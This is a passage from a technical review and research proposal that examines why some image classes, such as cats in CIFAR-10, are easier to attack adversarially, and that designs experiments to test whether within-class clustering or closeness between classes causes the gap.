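| Cat | 25.3% | 29.4% |

Automobiles were the strongest class and cats the weakest in all 20 combinations of four training methods and five attacks. This consistency suggests that the images themselves cause much of the gap, although all four methods are forms of adversarial training.

In 2026, researchers were still trying to reduce the robustness gap between classes. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that adversarial training often increases the differences in error between classes. *GF-Score* (2026), which describes a method for certifying robustness class by class, reviews many training methods designed to reduce these differences.

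Part of the gap comes from errors the network makes even without an attack. The TRADES network labelled only 710 of 1,000 unaltered cat images correctly. Under a stronger version of PGD, it labelled 262 correctly, which is 26% of all the cat images but 37% of those it labelled correctly before the attack.

PGD can also fail more often on some classes than on others. When a network gives an image similar scores for several classes, PGD may not find a useful direction. Tian and colleagues multiplied the scores by a constant before computing the attack's gradient. Against one defence, multiplying by 50 lowered overall robust accuracy from 60.7% to 50.4%. Robust accuracy for deer fell from 47.9% to 23.0%, but for horses it fell only from 70.5% to 66.9%. A weak attack can therefore distort comparisons between classes as well as overall robust accuracy.

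### What spread does in a simple model

*Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) proves that, for two Gaussian classes with different variances, an optimal ordinary classifier makes more errors on the class with the larger variance. This result applies to unaltered data, and under attack the class with the smaller variance can have more errors.

Suppose two equally common classes lie on a line. The narrow class has a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the wide class has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. The single cut that gives the fewest errors on unaltered data is at −0.78. If an attacker can move each point by up to 1, the best cut is at −0.34.

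| Cut | Largest perturbation | Errors, narrow class | Errors, wide class |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.78, best without attack | None | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| −0.78, best without attack | 1 | 11.0% | 8.3% |
| −0.34, best under attack | 1 | 4.8% | 12.1% |

The two classes are equally dense at the cut that is best without an attack, so a very small perturbation adds the same number of errors to each. A larger perturbation reaches further into the dense centre of the narrow class, which becomes the weaker one. Adversarial training moves the cut towards the wide class, which lowers total errors but leaves the wide class with 2.5 times as many as the narrow one.

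Spread can therefore produce a gap between classes like the one in adversarially trained networks, but its effect depends on where training places the boundary. The model also has only one cluster per class, so it doesn't support the claim that having several clusters makes a class easier to attack.

### Cats, dogs and other close neighbours

A class may also be easier to attack because another class lies close to it. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) attributes differences in robustness between classes to unequal distances between them, and finds that cats lie closer to dogs, birds and deer than to automobiles and trucks. It infers these distances from the confusion matrix, a table of which classes a network mistakes for which, so using them to explain the network's mistakes is partly circular. Pan, Ahmed and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial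 Attacks*, instead measured distances between classes in a trained model and used them to predict which wrong classes the model would assign to attacked images.

In the test with 1,000 cat images, the attack made the TRADES network label 254 as dogs, 139 as frogs, 113 as deer, 82 as birds and 53 as horses. Only 97 were labeled as one of the four vehicle classes. Other animals made up 87% of the wrong labels, although only five of the nine possible wrong classes are animals.

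Tian and colleagues tested the effect of dogs by removing all dog images from the training set and retraining. Of 200 cat images that the attack had previously caused to be labeled "dog", 119 now kept the label "cat", and the other 81 were assigned to a different class. For the standard network in the table, 119 more correctly classified images would raise the robust accuracy of cats from 25.3% to about 37%, close to that of deer and dogs. Dogs may therefore explain why cats are the weakest class, but only part of the gap between cats and automobiles. Other nearby animals could explain some of the rest.

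In another experiment, the researchers kept all ten classes but reduced the TRADES penalty for dogs from 6 to 0.5. Robust accuracy rose from 26.2% to 33.6% for cats and fell from 43.0% to 34.1% for dogs. The cat images were as varied as before, so a change in variety cannot explain the improvement for cats. More likely, the boundary between cats and dogs moved towards the dogs.

Tian and colleagues replaced the background of every cat test image with plain white, without retraining the network. Robust accuracy for cats rose from 26.2% to 40.3%, while clean accuracy rose only from 71.0% to 74.2%. Most of the improvement came from fewer confusions with dogs, which fell from 254 to 136, while confusions with airplanes rose from 34 to 76. The effect of variety is hard to isolate here, because the white backgrounds made the images more uniform but may also have moved the cats away from dogs and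 towards airplanes.

The group also added coloured backgrounds to MNIST, with some digits sharing a colour. After adversarial training, attacks mostly made the classifier mistake a digit for another with the same background. This is good evidence that closeness between classes affects where attacks succeed, because the researchers chose which digits would look alike.

### Similar and dissimilar bird species

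Cui, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Dataset Granularity*, varied the similarity of classes while keeping their number fixed. They selected three sets of 50 species from CUB-200, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species: one set that is hard to tell apart, one that is easy, and one chosen at random. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on each set, then ran DeepFool, an attack that searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the label.

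| Set of 50 species | Mean perturbation, relative to image length | Accuracy when DeepFool had only five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 0.95% | 1.07% |
| Random | 1.59% | 3.74% |
| Dissimilar | 2.16% | 6.94% |

Fooling the network for dissimilar species took perturbations 2.3 times as long as fooling the one for similar species. Every network had 50 labels, so the number of wrong labels available to the attacker cannot explain the difference.

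The selection method mixes spread within a species with distance between species. Cui and colleagues represented each species by its medoid, the most central image in a feature space. For two species, their separation score is the share of images that lie closer to their own medoid than to the other. If the images of each species are normally distributed along a line with a standard deviation of 1, and the medoids are 4 apart, the score is 0.98. Doubling the standard deviation or halving the distance between the medoids lowers it to 0.84.

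With a cut halfway between the medoids, the average distance from an image to the cut is 2.0 in the original case. Doubling the spread raises it to 2.3, because many images also move away from the cut, while moving the medoids closer together lowers it to 1.2. The short perturbations for similar species are therefore more consistent with the species being close together than with images varying widely within each species. This is only suggestive, since distances in feature space may not match distances in pixels.

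### Coarser labels and fewer labels

In *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020) found that coarser labels made networks more robust, the opposite of what we would expect if joining different kinds of image under one label made a network fragile. They chose one CIFAR-10 class as the target and trained nine networks. The simplest network had two labels, the target and "other". Each further network separated one more class from "other", up to the full ten labels. They tested all nine in the same way, counting an attack as successful only if it moved an image into or out of the target class.

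The researchers used adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and repeated the experiment with 20 random orders of the classes. Robust accuracy was higher with fewer labels. Reducing the number of labels from ten to six made little difference, but reducing it to four or two raised robust accuracy considerably.

This seems to contradict the feature-averaging experiment, where networks trained with ten labels were more robust than those trained with two. Those networks had no adversarial training, which may explain the difference. In the same group's simulations, adversarial training already partly separated the clusters, so finer labels would add less.

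The test may also favour the two-label network, which was trained on the distinction being tested. If the test images keep CIFAR-10's usual proportions, a network that always returned "other" would be right 90% of the time under any attack. Some of the gain could therefore come from the network labelling more images "other".

Qian and colleagues also combined ten networks, each trained to separate one class from the rest. The combination of ResNet-18 networks had a robust accuracy of 63.5% under 20-step PGD with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, compared with 61.5% for one ten-class network. Grouping nine classes under one label in each network apparently did no harm, but the combination also has about ten times as many weights as the single network.

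Coarse-then-fine classifiers, which use one network to choose a broad group and another to choose a class within it, have given mixed results. Qian and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into animals and objects, and their classifier was less robust than a single ten-class network. Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues (2019) used the same division in *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* and raised robust accuracy from 38.77% to 45.46%. But their single-network baseline was weak, and a published ten-class network that they also list reached 44.72%. On MNIST, where they grouped the digits by clustering a network's features, robust accuracy fell from 87.13% to 84.72%.

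Qian and colleagues also divided CIFAR-10 into its first five and last five classes, as in the feature-averaging experiment, and robustness was lower than when they divided it into animals and objects. The numerical division separates cats from dogs, automobiles from trucks, and airplanes from ships, so the first network must distinguish several pairs of similar classes. This also makes the feature-averaging result harder to interpret, because its two-label task both combines unlike classes and separates similar ones.

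### Certified radius and the number of labels

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also used randomized smoothing, which gives many noisy copies of an image to a network and returns the most common label. If that label has probability p_A, the runner-up has probability p_B and the noise has standard deviation σ, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can change the answer. The researchers calculated this certified radius for subsets of the CIFAR-10 labels and found that the average radius rose as the subsets became smaller.

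This result is unsurprising given the formula, because removing a label can eliminate the runner-up but can't add a new competing label. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the noisy copies of a cat image are labelled "cat", "dog" and "deer" with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The radius is 0.34. Removing "dog" and giving its share to "cat" raises the radius to 0.64, while doing the same with "deer" raises it only to 0.42. The average over all subsets of one size combines these cases, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from removing a close neighbour.

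### Compact features, noise and attacks

A more direct test of spread is to make each class more compact and check whether the network becomes more robust. In *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) did this in feature space by assigning each class its own block of features and penalizing activity outside that block. With 512 features and 100 classes, each class gets five features.

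The method helped most against wrong training labels. On CIFAR-100 with 90% label noise, it reached 74.21% accuracy, compared with 52.74% for ordinary training. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it also improved accuracy under random noise and the single-step fast gradient sign method, but it did only about as well as ordinary training under 20-step PGD.

These results suggest that compact features alone do not protect against strong attacks. The gain against single-step attacks probably comes from a less informative gradient, since larger margins should also have helped against PGD. Samanta and colleagues prove that their features withstand changes made directly to them, up to a certain size, but the proof does not cover changes to the pixels.

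Some studies of feature geometry don't involve attacks. In *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hazratian and Zia (2026) linked neighbouring images within each CIFAR-10 class in feature space and measured the resulting graphs for versions of a ResNet-18 saved during training. Across these versions, accuracy on shifted test data, such as new or corrupted photographs, had a rank correlation of −0.88 with the complexity of the graphs and 0.68 with the overlap between neighbourhoods.

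Simpler measures did as well. For example, the average length of the feature vectors had a correlation of −0.91 with accuracy. The versions also came from successive stages of training, so any quantity that changes steadily during training could correlate with accuracy. Hazratian and Zia averaged their measures over classes, so their results don't show whether the more complex classes were easier to attack.

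*Estimating the Robustness of Classification Models* (2021) groups each network's features with k-means, a standard clustering method, and checks how well the groups match the true classes. This match had a rank correlation of 0.79 with robustness to image corruptions. The study also relates clustering to accuracy under attack, but both comparisons are between networks, not classes. A good match shows that classes are easy to separate, not how many clusters each class has.

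Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, measured how far attacks move an image's features. They trained 48 small networks on 1,000 MNIST images, either without a defence or with adversarial training using one of three single-step attacks, and projected the features to three dimensions before measuring them. When they tested each network against the attack used in its training, the defences with smaller losses of accuracy had larger movements of features.

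Much of this reversal arises because the attacks differed in strength. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel value by the full budget. The attack the researchers call ℓ∞ changes only the most sensitive value by that much and the others by less. At the same budget, undefended networks lost 23.2 points of accuracy to the fast gradient sign method but 5.5 to the ℓ∞ attack. The table shows the results for all networks under the fast gradient sign method at the largest budget.

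| Training | Accuracy lost, in points | Movement of features, relative to their spread |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.6 | 0.414 |
| ℓ∞ attack | 72.1 | 0.300 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 32.6 | 0.206 |

Accuracy and the geometric measure give the same ranking in this common test. However, the measure describes how stable features are under attack, not how varied or clustered a class is.

### Why ten classes are too few

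To test whether varied classes are weaker, one could measure the variety and robust accuracy of each class and correlate the two. With n classes, a correlation r is significant at the 5% level if

|r| > t / √(n − 2 + t²)

where t is the two-sided critical value of Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. For ten classes, t is 2.306 and the threshold is 0.63.

| Dataset | Classes | Smallest significant correlation |
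|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.06 |

Even if the true correlation between image variety and vulnerability were 0.5, a study of ten classes would find a significant correlation only about 30% of the time, while a study of 100 classes would almost always find one. Testing several measures of variety raises the risk of a false positive. With ten independent measures and no real effect, the chance that at least one appears significant is 40%.

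A significant correlation on CIFAR-10 could still be misleading. In Tian and colleagues' figures for standard adversarial training, robust accuracy averages 66.3% for the four vehicle classes and 42.8% for the six animal classes. Being an animal class has a correlation of 0.77 with weakness, well above the threshold for significance, so any property more common among animals would also tend to correlate with weakness. Animals may have more varied poses and form more clusters, but each animal class also has five other animal classes as possible neighbours, while each vehicle class has only three other vehicle classes.

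Controlling for the distance to the nearest class would help separate these causes, but it would raise the threshold for ten classes to 0.67. ImageNet has far more classes, but its usual test set has only 50 images per class, so the sampling error in a class's robust accuracy can reach 7 percentage points. Its classes are also not independent, since more than 100 of them are dog breeds. ImageNet would still give a much stronger test than CIFAR-10.

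The experiments with cats and dogs show that a nearby class can make another class easier to attack. No study appears to have tested whether classes with more clusters are also easier to attack after controlling for nearby classes.

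## Experiments that could confirm or refute the link

Even a strong correlation between cluster counts and vulnerability would not show that clusters cause vulnerability. Li, Fan and colleagues argue that a causal test has to check whether robustness rises when researchers weaken the suspected cause and falls when they strengthen it. Papers on defences usually report only the increase in robustness.

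### Published tests

Li, Fan and colleagues applied this rule to the ratio of the distance between classes to the distance within them. They trained a ResNet-50 on three sets of images, each with 11 classes and 1,000 training images per class. In the "style" set, each class was a photo-editing style applied to the same photographs, so images within a class often differed more than images from different classes. The "content" set used 11 ImageNet categories. In the "band" set, each class was random noise with pixel values drawn from one of 11 brightness bands. Accuracy under attack by the fast gradient sign method was lowest for styles and highest for bands, the same order as the ratio. Accuracy under attack fell when the researchers made the bands overlap.

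The three sets differ in much more than the ratio. Each band is about 23 grey levels wide, so a classifier that uses only average brightness can withstand a change of nearly 12 grey levels in every value, more than the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8. Li, Fan and colleagues suggest a more rigorous test that uses a generator to produce non-trivial images at a chosen ratio. That would test closeness between classes, but testing the fragmentation and merging explanations would also require varying the number of clusters per class.

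In *Utilizing a null class to restrict decision spaces*, Roos (2020) trained a small network to tell apart two classes of three-pixel images, downward ramps (neighbouring values of 2/3 and 1/3) and upward ramps (1/3 and 2/3). A ramp could be on the left or the right, so each class formed two separate clusters. The network divided the whole cube of possible images between the two labels, and its boundary passed close to many real examples. Roos then added random images with a third label, "null". The two ramp regions shrank to tight pieces around the real examples, and it became nearly impossible to switch the network's label from one ramp to the other without changing what the image showed.

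The second network isolated the clusters yet resisted confusion between the ramps, which seems to be evidence against the fragmentation explanation. But an attacker can still push an image into the "null" region, and the tight pieces make that easier. If "null" counts as a wrong label, the margins may well have shrunk.

The five experiments below are new proposals, though several extend published experiments. They test the version of the fragmentation explanation that is consistent with the path-finding results, in which scattered clusters bring more decision boundary close to a class's images even if the class's region is connected.

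### Measuring boundary without an attack

The fragmentation and merging explanations both predict that a class with several clusters is vulnerable to attack, but only fragmentation requires extra decision boundary. They also imply different remedies, since training a network to tell the clusters apart should help only if merging caused the vulnerability.

The slope of adversarial error at small budgets gives the density-weighted boundary area, so an area measured this way can't independently explain vulnerability at those budgets. Researchers can avoid this circularity by drawing straight lines between randomly chosen images and counting how often the predicted class changes along each one. By Crofton's formula, the average number of times that random straight lines cross a surface is proportional to its area.

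The simulated data of Li, Pan and colleagues, with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, show that this count and the margin can vary independently. The table gives the average number of crossings on the line between two cluster centres, across all 45 pairs.

| Classifier | Distance from a centre to the boundary | Crossings per line |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 17.5 | 0.56 |
| Nearest centre | 39.2 | 0.56 |
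| Ball around each A centre | 38.8 | 1.00 |

The averaging classifier is the weakest, although it has no more crossings than the nearest-centre rule. The balls add crossings because a line between two A clusters leaves one ball and enters another.

For real networks, the count will miss much of the boundary that attacks cross, because photographs differ mostly in directions that hardly affect the label, and lines between them will rarely cross those parts of the boundary. The search by Paiton and colleagues for many perpendicular perturbations can supplement the count. If the second-shortest perturbation is much longer than the first, a single surface runs close to the image, and if ten have similar lengths, the image has boundary on many sides. For an image at the centre of an A cluster, the second perturbation is twice as long as the first under averaging but only 15% longer under the nearest-centre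 rule.

### Design 1: more clusters per class

Design 1 varies the number of clusters per class in simulated data while keeping the distance between clusters fixed. Li, Pan and colleagues have compared training on class labels with training on cluster labels for ten clusters, using 1,000 images, ten hidden neurons and 100 steps. An extension would use 1, 5, 20 and 80 clusters per class. The cluster centres would stay perpendicular to one another and 55.4 from the origin, so any two would be 78.4 apart regardless of the number of clusters.

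In the first series, each class gets 8,000 training images. With 80 clusters, that leaves only 100 images per cluster, so a second series would use 100 images per cluster regardless of the number of clusters. All networks should have the same width, with at least 160 hidden neurons, because a network with fewer neurons than clusters cannot give each cluster its own neuron.

The experiment would compare a network trained on class labels, one trained on cluster labels, and the nearest-centre rule. The rule would show whether adding clusters makes the task itself harder. The geometry gives the following distances from a cluster centre to the boundary.

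| Clusters per class | Neurons average over the class | Cluster outputs that still contain the class sum | Nearest centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 27.7 | 39.2 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 16.3 | 39.2 |
| 80 | 4.4 | 8.6 | 39.2 |

The third column describes the fragile solution that fits cluster labels perfectly. The experiment would show whether a network trained on cluster labels learns this solution or reaches the nearest-centre distance. The researchers should convert the network's outputs to two classes by taking the class of the cluster with the highest output, because adding the outputs lets an attacker spread the change over many clusters.

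Noise in the test images shifts these distances by only about 1, so even the averaging network with 80 clusters per class would label nearly all clean images correctly. Differences in clean accuracy therefore could not explain differences in margin.

The proof by Li, Pan and colleagues makes the outcome fairly predictable for two-layer networks that start from small weights. The outcome is uncertain for deeper networks, larger learning rates and clusters that share features. Suppose half of each centre's squared length lies in a direction common to its class, and training still averages over the clusters. The distance is then 30.4 with five clusters per class and 27.9 with 80, and never falls below 27.7, while the nearest-centre distance remains 39.2. Averaging over dogs that share many features would therefore do limited harm, however many clusters they form.

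### Image datasets with a known best classifier

Simulated clusters look nothing like photographs, while for real photographs nobody knows how robust an accurate classifier could be. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, built datasets between these extremes. They took face photographs from a dataset called CelebA and digits from MNIST, and fitted a mixture of factor analysers to each class. This model covers a curved set of images with many flat Gaussian sheets. Each sheet generates an image as

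x = Az + μ + η

where μ is the sheet's centre, z is a short list of random numbers, A converts them into changes along the sheet, and η is a little noise in every pixel. The face models used ten numbers in z and the digit models six.

Richardson and Weiss then drew new training and test images from the fitted models. They knew the exact probability density of each class, so they could compute the Bayes-optimal classifier, which picks the class with the higher density at each point. No classifier can be more accurate on average. They made 15 two-class datasets this way, 12 of faces (such as smiling or not smiling) and three of digits.

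Their theorems show that the optimal classifier can be robust or fragile, depending on the noise. If all sheets have the same small noise and the same spread along the sheet, the optimal boundary lies about halfway between the sheets of the two classes. If one class is much narrower than the other in some direction, the boundary lies close to the narrow class. Suppose that, in one direction, both classes have a mean of 0 but standard deviations of 0.01 and 1. The two densities are equal at about ±0.03, so a change of that size moves a typical image of the narrow class across the boundary. Neither theorem depends on the number of pixels.

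They produced the fragile case by adding one broad sheet to each class. The average ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool the optimal male/female classifier fell from 3.3 to 0.9. One extra sheet among many had a large effect because it was broad, so a test of cluster number has to keep the noise equal across clusters.

They then trained ordinary convolutional networks on the 15 datasets with equal noise. All 15 networks were accurate but fragile. For smiling faces, the average adversarial perturbation was 0.86 for the network and 3.14 for the optimal classifier. Using up to a million training images, or wider or deeper networks, did not significantly improve robustness. A support vector machine with a radial kernel, which scores an image by its closeness to stored training images, reached 2.23 on the same data. Its scores become nearly flat far from the stored images, so a gradient-free attack would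 be a useful check on that figure.

These results point to training as the cause of the weakness, since a robust and accurate classifier existed for every dataset. In a smaller experiment, Richardson and Weiss made two classes, each consisting of noisy copies of a single face. The optimal boundary was a plane halfway between the faces, but the trained network was still fragile. Each class had only one cluster, so the weakness cannot have come from averaging over a class's clusters or from boundaries between them. At most, the number of clusters can explain why some classes or networks are weaker than others.

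The digit models have 25 sheets per class, so researchers could run a more realistic version of Design 1 by keeping 1, 5 or all 25 sheets per class and training a network on images from each version. Going from 5 to 25 sheets raises the number of opposite-class pairs from 25 to 625, and some of those pairs will be close. The smaller sets should therefore include the closest pair from the full set, so that the optimal classifier's guaranteed margin stays the same. If the network's margin fell as sheets were added while the optimal classifier's did not, the number of clusters would be affecting training.

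### Design 2: regrouping the classes of CIFAR-100

CIFAR-100 comes with 20 groups of five classes, such as orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) lists the groups in its experiments on robustness. Design 2 trains networks on 20 labels of five classes each, grouping the classes by meaning, at random, or by closeness in feature space. The images, the number of labels and the number of images per label stay the same.

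Earlier papers have used parts of this design. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) builds CIFAR subsets with similar, different and random groups to study how networks adapt to new kinds of data. *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) regroups CIFAR-10 into two classes in several ways and compares training on the two labels with training on the original ten. When the two classes were animals and vehicles, training on the ten labels raised clean accuracy from 98.42% to 99.20%.

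Both explanations predict that random groups of classes will be vulnerable to adversarial attack. Five unrelated classes lie far apart, with images from other groups between them, so separating them from those groups may take more boundary, as the fragmentation explanation requires. The five classes also share few features, so a network that learns one rule per label has to average over dissimilar classes, as the merging explanation requires.

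Closeness between classes predicts the same weakness. When classes are grouped at random, about 96% of related pairs, such as maples and oaks, land in different groups, so the classifier must tell them apart. Two additions help to separate the three causes.

The first addition is a network trained on all 100 labels. Researchers can score this one network under every grouping by counting an error only when the predicted class belongs to another group. Its training does not depend on the grouping, so any loss it suffers under random groups comes from which boundaries count as errors. A network trained on random group labels may lose more. With G for the robust accuracy of networks trained on group labels and F for that of the 100-label network,

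extra loss = (G_meaning − G_random) − (F_meaning − F_random)

Suppose G falls from 50% to 35% and F falls from 52% to 46%. G then loses 15 − 6 = 9 points more than F, and this extra loss must come from training with unlike classes under one label. The subtraction also removes any benefit that 100 labels bring equally to both groupings.

The merging explanation predicts a positive extra loss. It also predicts that the network trained on random groups will have shorter margins than the 100-label network, but no more label changes along lines between images. If the extra loss came with more label changes, fragmentation would be the better explanation. If there were no extra loss, fragmentation or close rivals could still explain the weakness of random groups.

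The second addition addresses that case by splitting each of the 20 original groups into its two closest pairs of classes and one single class. The resulting 40 pairs and 20 singles can form 20 new groups, each with two pairs and one single from three different original groups. Each new group then contains at least three unrelated kinds of object, while 80 of the 100 classes keep a close relative under the same label. Much of the weakness of random groups should disappear if closeness between classes with different labels causes it, but most should remain if scattered clusters cause it.

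Fine labels can also change clean accuracy. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) compares fine and broad labels on a task with two broad classes, each with four subclasses. Fine labels gave higher accuracy only when the dataset was small, and on real images they favoured networks with more parameters. If their benefit differs between groupings, the subtraction will not remove it. Researchers should therefore repeat the calculation using only images that are classified correctly under all four combinations of network and grouping.

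Random groupings also need to be repeated, because one draw may separate maples from oaks and another may not. Training a new network on each of ten draws would show how much the result depends on the draw.

Another control could split each group into five random subsets of images, giving the network 100 labels that don't match the classes. But the network could only memorize these labels, and Fort found that networks trained on random labels were easier to attack with one shared perturbation. Poor results in this control could therefore be due to memorization.

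### Design 3: regression across classes

The first two designs manipulate the labels, whereas Design 3 looks for a relationship in a network trained on ordinary classes. For image i in class c, one can fit

log(margin_i) = a + b log(K_c) + g log(D_i) + h A_c + u_c + e_i

Here K_c is the number of clusters in the class, D_i is the distance from the image to the nearest other class, and A_c is the class's clean accuracy. The term u_c covers whatever else the images of a class share, and e_i is the remaining error. The cluster count should stay stable across a range of settings, and the distance should be measured with a network other than the one under attack. One reason to include D_i is that Pan and colleagues found feature distances useful for predicting which wrong classes attacks produce.

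The main estimate is b, which is −1 if doubling the number of clusters (K) halves the margin and 0 if it makes no difference. Ten classes are too few for this regression, so CIFAR-100 is the smallest suitable dataset. Images of one class have the same K, so its 10,000 test images give less information about b than 10,000 independent observations would. If differences between classes make up 10% of the variance in margins, the test images are equivalent to about 920 independent ones.

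If extra clusters cause both ordinary errors and short margins, controlling for clean accuracy removes part of their effect, so it's best to report b with and without this control.

Feature averaging creates another difficulty, because a class with many clusters also weakens its rivals. If a network averages over perpendicular clusters and weights them all equally, the distance from a cluster centre in class c to the boundary with class r is

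√(d / (K_c + K_r))

If the nearest rival class has ten clusters and d is 3,072, a class with two clusters has a distance of 16.0 and a class with eight has 13.1. Quadrupling the number of clusters therefore reduces the distance by only 18%. In a two-class network, both classes have the same distance even if one has a single cluster and the other has nine. A regression on a class's own count could miss the effect almost completely, so a second version should use the combined count K_c + K_r.

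Adding the number of label changes near each image to the regression would help distinguish the explanations. Under the fragmentation explanation, b should shrink towards zero because this number accounts for the effect. Under the merging explanation, b should stay negative but shrink in a network trained with a separate label for each cluster.

### Design 4: the direction of the shortest attacks

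If the boundary between a class's own clusters makes the class vulnerable, the shortest attacks on its images should often cross that boundary. The direction of these attacks is more informative than the position of the crossing. An ordinary network's perturbations are so short that every crossing lies next to the original image, so its position does not show whether the attack crossed the boundary between clusters.

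For each image, researchers would compute the cosine between the shortest perturbation and the direction to the centre of another cluster of the same class, then repeat this for the clusters of rival classes. The simulated data give the expected cosine for a cluster centre when each class has five clusters.

| Boundary | Cosine with own other clusters | Cosine with rival clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0 | 0.45 for every one |
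| Nearest centre | 0.5 | 1 for the nearest, 0.5 for the others |
| Rival cluster halfway to an own cluster | 1 for that cluster | 1 for the one in between |

A positive cosine with the class's other clusters would support the fragmentation explanation only if it were about as high as the cosine with the nearest rival, since even the nearest-centre rule gives 0.5. Averaging would instead produce attacks that move towards many rival clusters at once.

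In input space, all these cosines will be small, because attacks change images in largely different directions from those in which photographs differ. The useful baseline is therefore the cosines for random groups of images from the same class. If the real clusters give no higher cosines than these groups, the attacks are unrelated to the clusters. Measuring the change in an early layer's features and using ten or more perpendicular perturbations per image would make a weak relationship easier to detect.

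This design also cannot assume that a gap separates the clusters, because Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that straight lines between photographs of the same class mostly stay in that class. Researchers should therefore analyse separately the pairs of clusters whose connecting lines leave the class. Another reason for doubt is that attacks may cross a different kind of boundary from the one that separates photographs. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary between two test images had a smaller mean curvature than the boundary between an image and its adversarial version.

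### Design 5: changing the clusters directly

Design 5 keeps the images and labels fixed and changes how the network arranges them. Two added losses can do this. With z for an image's features and y for its class, the one-cluster loss is

L + α ‖z − c_y‖²

where L is the ordinary loss, c_y is a centre learned for the class and α sets the strength of the pull. The several-cluster loss replaces c_y with the nearest of m centres for the class and adds a penalty when those centres come close together. Training with m = 1, 2, 5 and 10 would show whether the effect grows with the number of clusters.

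The version with several clusters per class can fail unnoticed if the network puts nearly all images of a class in one cluster, as it did for Li, Fan and colleagues. Assigning each centre an equal share of the images would prevent this, but it might split groups that belong together. A control with randomly assigned centres would show whether the clusters have to match real similarities between images.

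All networks should scale their features to the same length, since otherwise a network can reduce the added loss by shrinking its features. With a linear output layer, each class's region in the last feature space is always convex, so several clusters of the same class still share one region. Half of the networks should therefore replace this layer with a rule that picks the class of the nearest centre, which allows several regions per class.

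Researchers would adjust α and the length of training until the clean accuracies of all networks were within half a percentage point of each other. They would compare margins only on images that every network labels correctly. If several clusters lengthen the margins, the result favours the merging explanation. If the clusters shorten the margins and the number of label changes rises, the result favours fragmentation.

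*Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) is a partial precedent. It trains networks layer by layer to separate the clusters of different classes, and reports a good balance between accuracy and robustness. It tested robustness with the fast gradient sign method and random noise, which are too weak to show that margins grew.

### Attacks that avoid false robustness

Each design compares networks with different labels, losses or output rules, any of which can make gradients less informative. A network could therefore appear more robust only because the attack worked less well on it. For every network, experimenters should measure robust accuracy with the full AutoAttack, and margins with a search for the shortest adversarial perturbation from several random starts. Ordinary networks need perturbation budgets far below the usual ones, because at the usual budgets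 they would all have zero robust accuracy.

The attack also has to aim at the right error. Suppose the 100-label network in Design 2 gives a photograph scores of 5.0 for "rose", 4.9 for "tulip" and 4.0 for "maple". A standard attack on its 100 labels will probably turn the rose into a tulip and stop. Both are flowers, so the groups by meaning count this as a failure, even if a slightly larger change would have produced a maple. The attacker should instead maximize

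(highest score outside the correct group) − (highest score inside it)

and try each of the 19 wrong groups in turn. Without this correction, fine labels could appear to help for a reason unrelated to the margin.

Attacks computed for one network are also weak evidence about another. In one of his MNIST tests, Roos computed adversarial images using a network without null training, then tested the null-trained networks on them. The best of those networks labelled nearly all of the images "null", but an attacker who knew about the null label would have computed the perturbations differently.

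An attack may be failing if robust accuracy stays above zero even at a very large budget, if accuracy falls further when the number of steps doubles, or if Square Attack succeeds where the gradient attacks fail. Design 1 offers a stricter check because the true distances are known. For the averaging classifier with five clusters per class, the true distance is 17.5, so an attack that finds a distance of 25 is not ready for use on photographs.

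### Predictions and refutations

| Design | Fragmentation | Merging | Number of regions does not matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulated clusters | Margins fall as clusters increase and label changes become more frequent; cluster labels do not help | Margins fall with class labels but much less with cluster labels | Margins stay level with either kind of label |
| 2. Regrouped CIFAR-100 | Random groups stay weak when close classes share a label, and have more label changes | Random groups lose more with group labels than with 100 labels | Weakness follows closeness between groups; no extra loss |
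| 3. Regression | b is negative and shrinks when label changes enter the regression | Margins fall with the combined cluster count; cluster labels weaken the effect | b is near zero after controls |
| 4. Attack direction | Towards the class's own other clusters as much as towards the nearest rival | Towards many rival clusters at once | Same as for random groups of images |
| 5. Added losses | Several clusters shorten margins | Several clusters lengthen margins | No difference |

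A result near zero refutes an explanation only if the experiment could have detected an effect large enough to matter. In Design 2, the extra loss is calculated from four accuracies. If each is near 50% and measured on 10,000 test images, the extra loss has a sampling error of about one percentage point, not counting variation between training runs, so three points is a reasonable minimum effect. For margins in Designs 3 and 5, the minimum could be a 10% change when the number of clusters doubles. Researchers should choose these minimums, the cluster-counting method and the attacks before they train the networks.

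The fragmentation explanation fails if Design 5 produces several clusters and more label changes per class but the margins do not shorten by at least 10%. If the label changes do not increase, Design 5 has not created the supposed cause and cannot test the explanation. The explanation also fails as an account of weak classes if random groups in Design 2 recover once close classes share a label.

Designs 2 and 5 would be the decisive tests of the merging explanation. The explanation fails for deep image classifiers if the extra loss is reliably below three points and separating the clusters does not lengthen the margins. A positive result in Design 1 would not change that conclusion, because it would only confirm that averaging occurs in simulated data.

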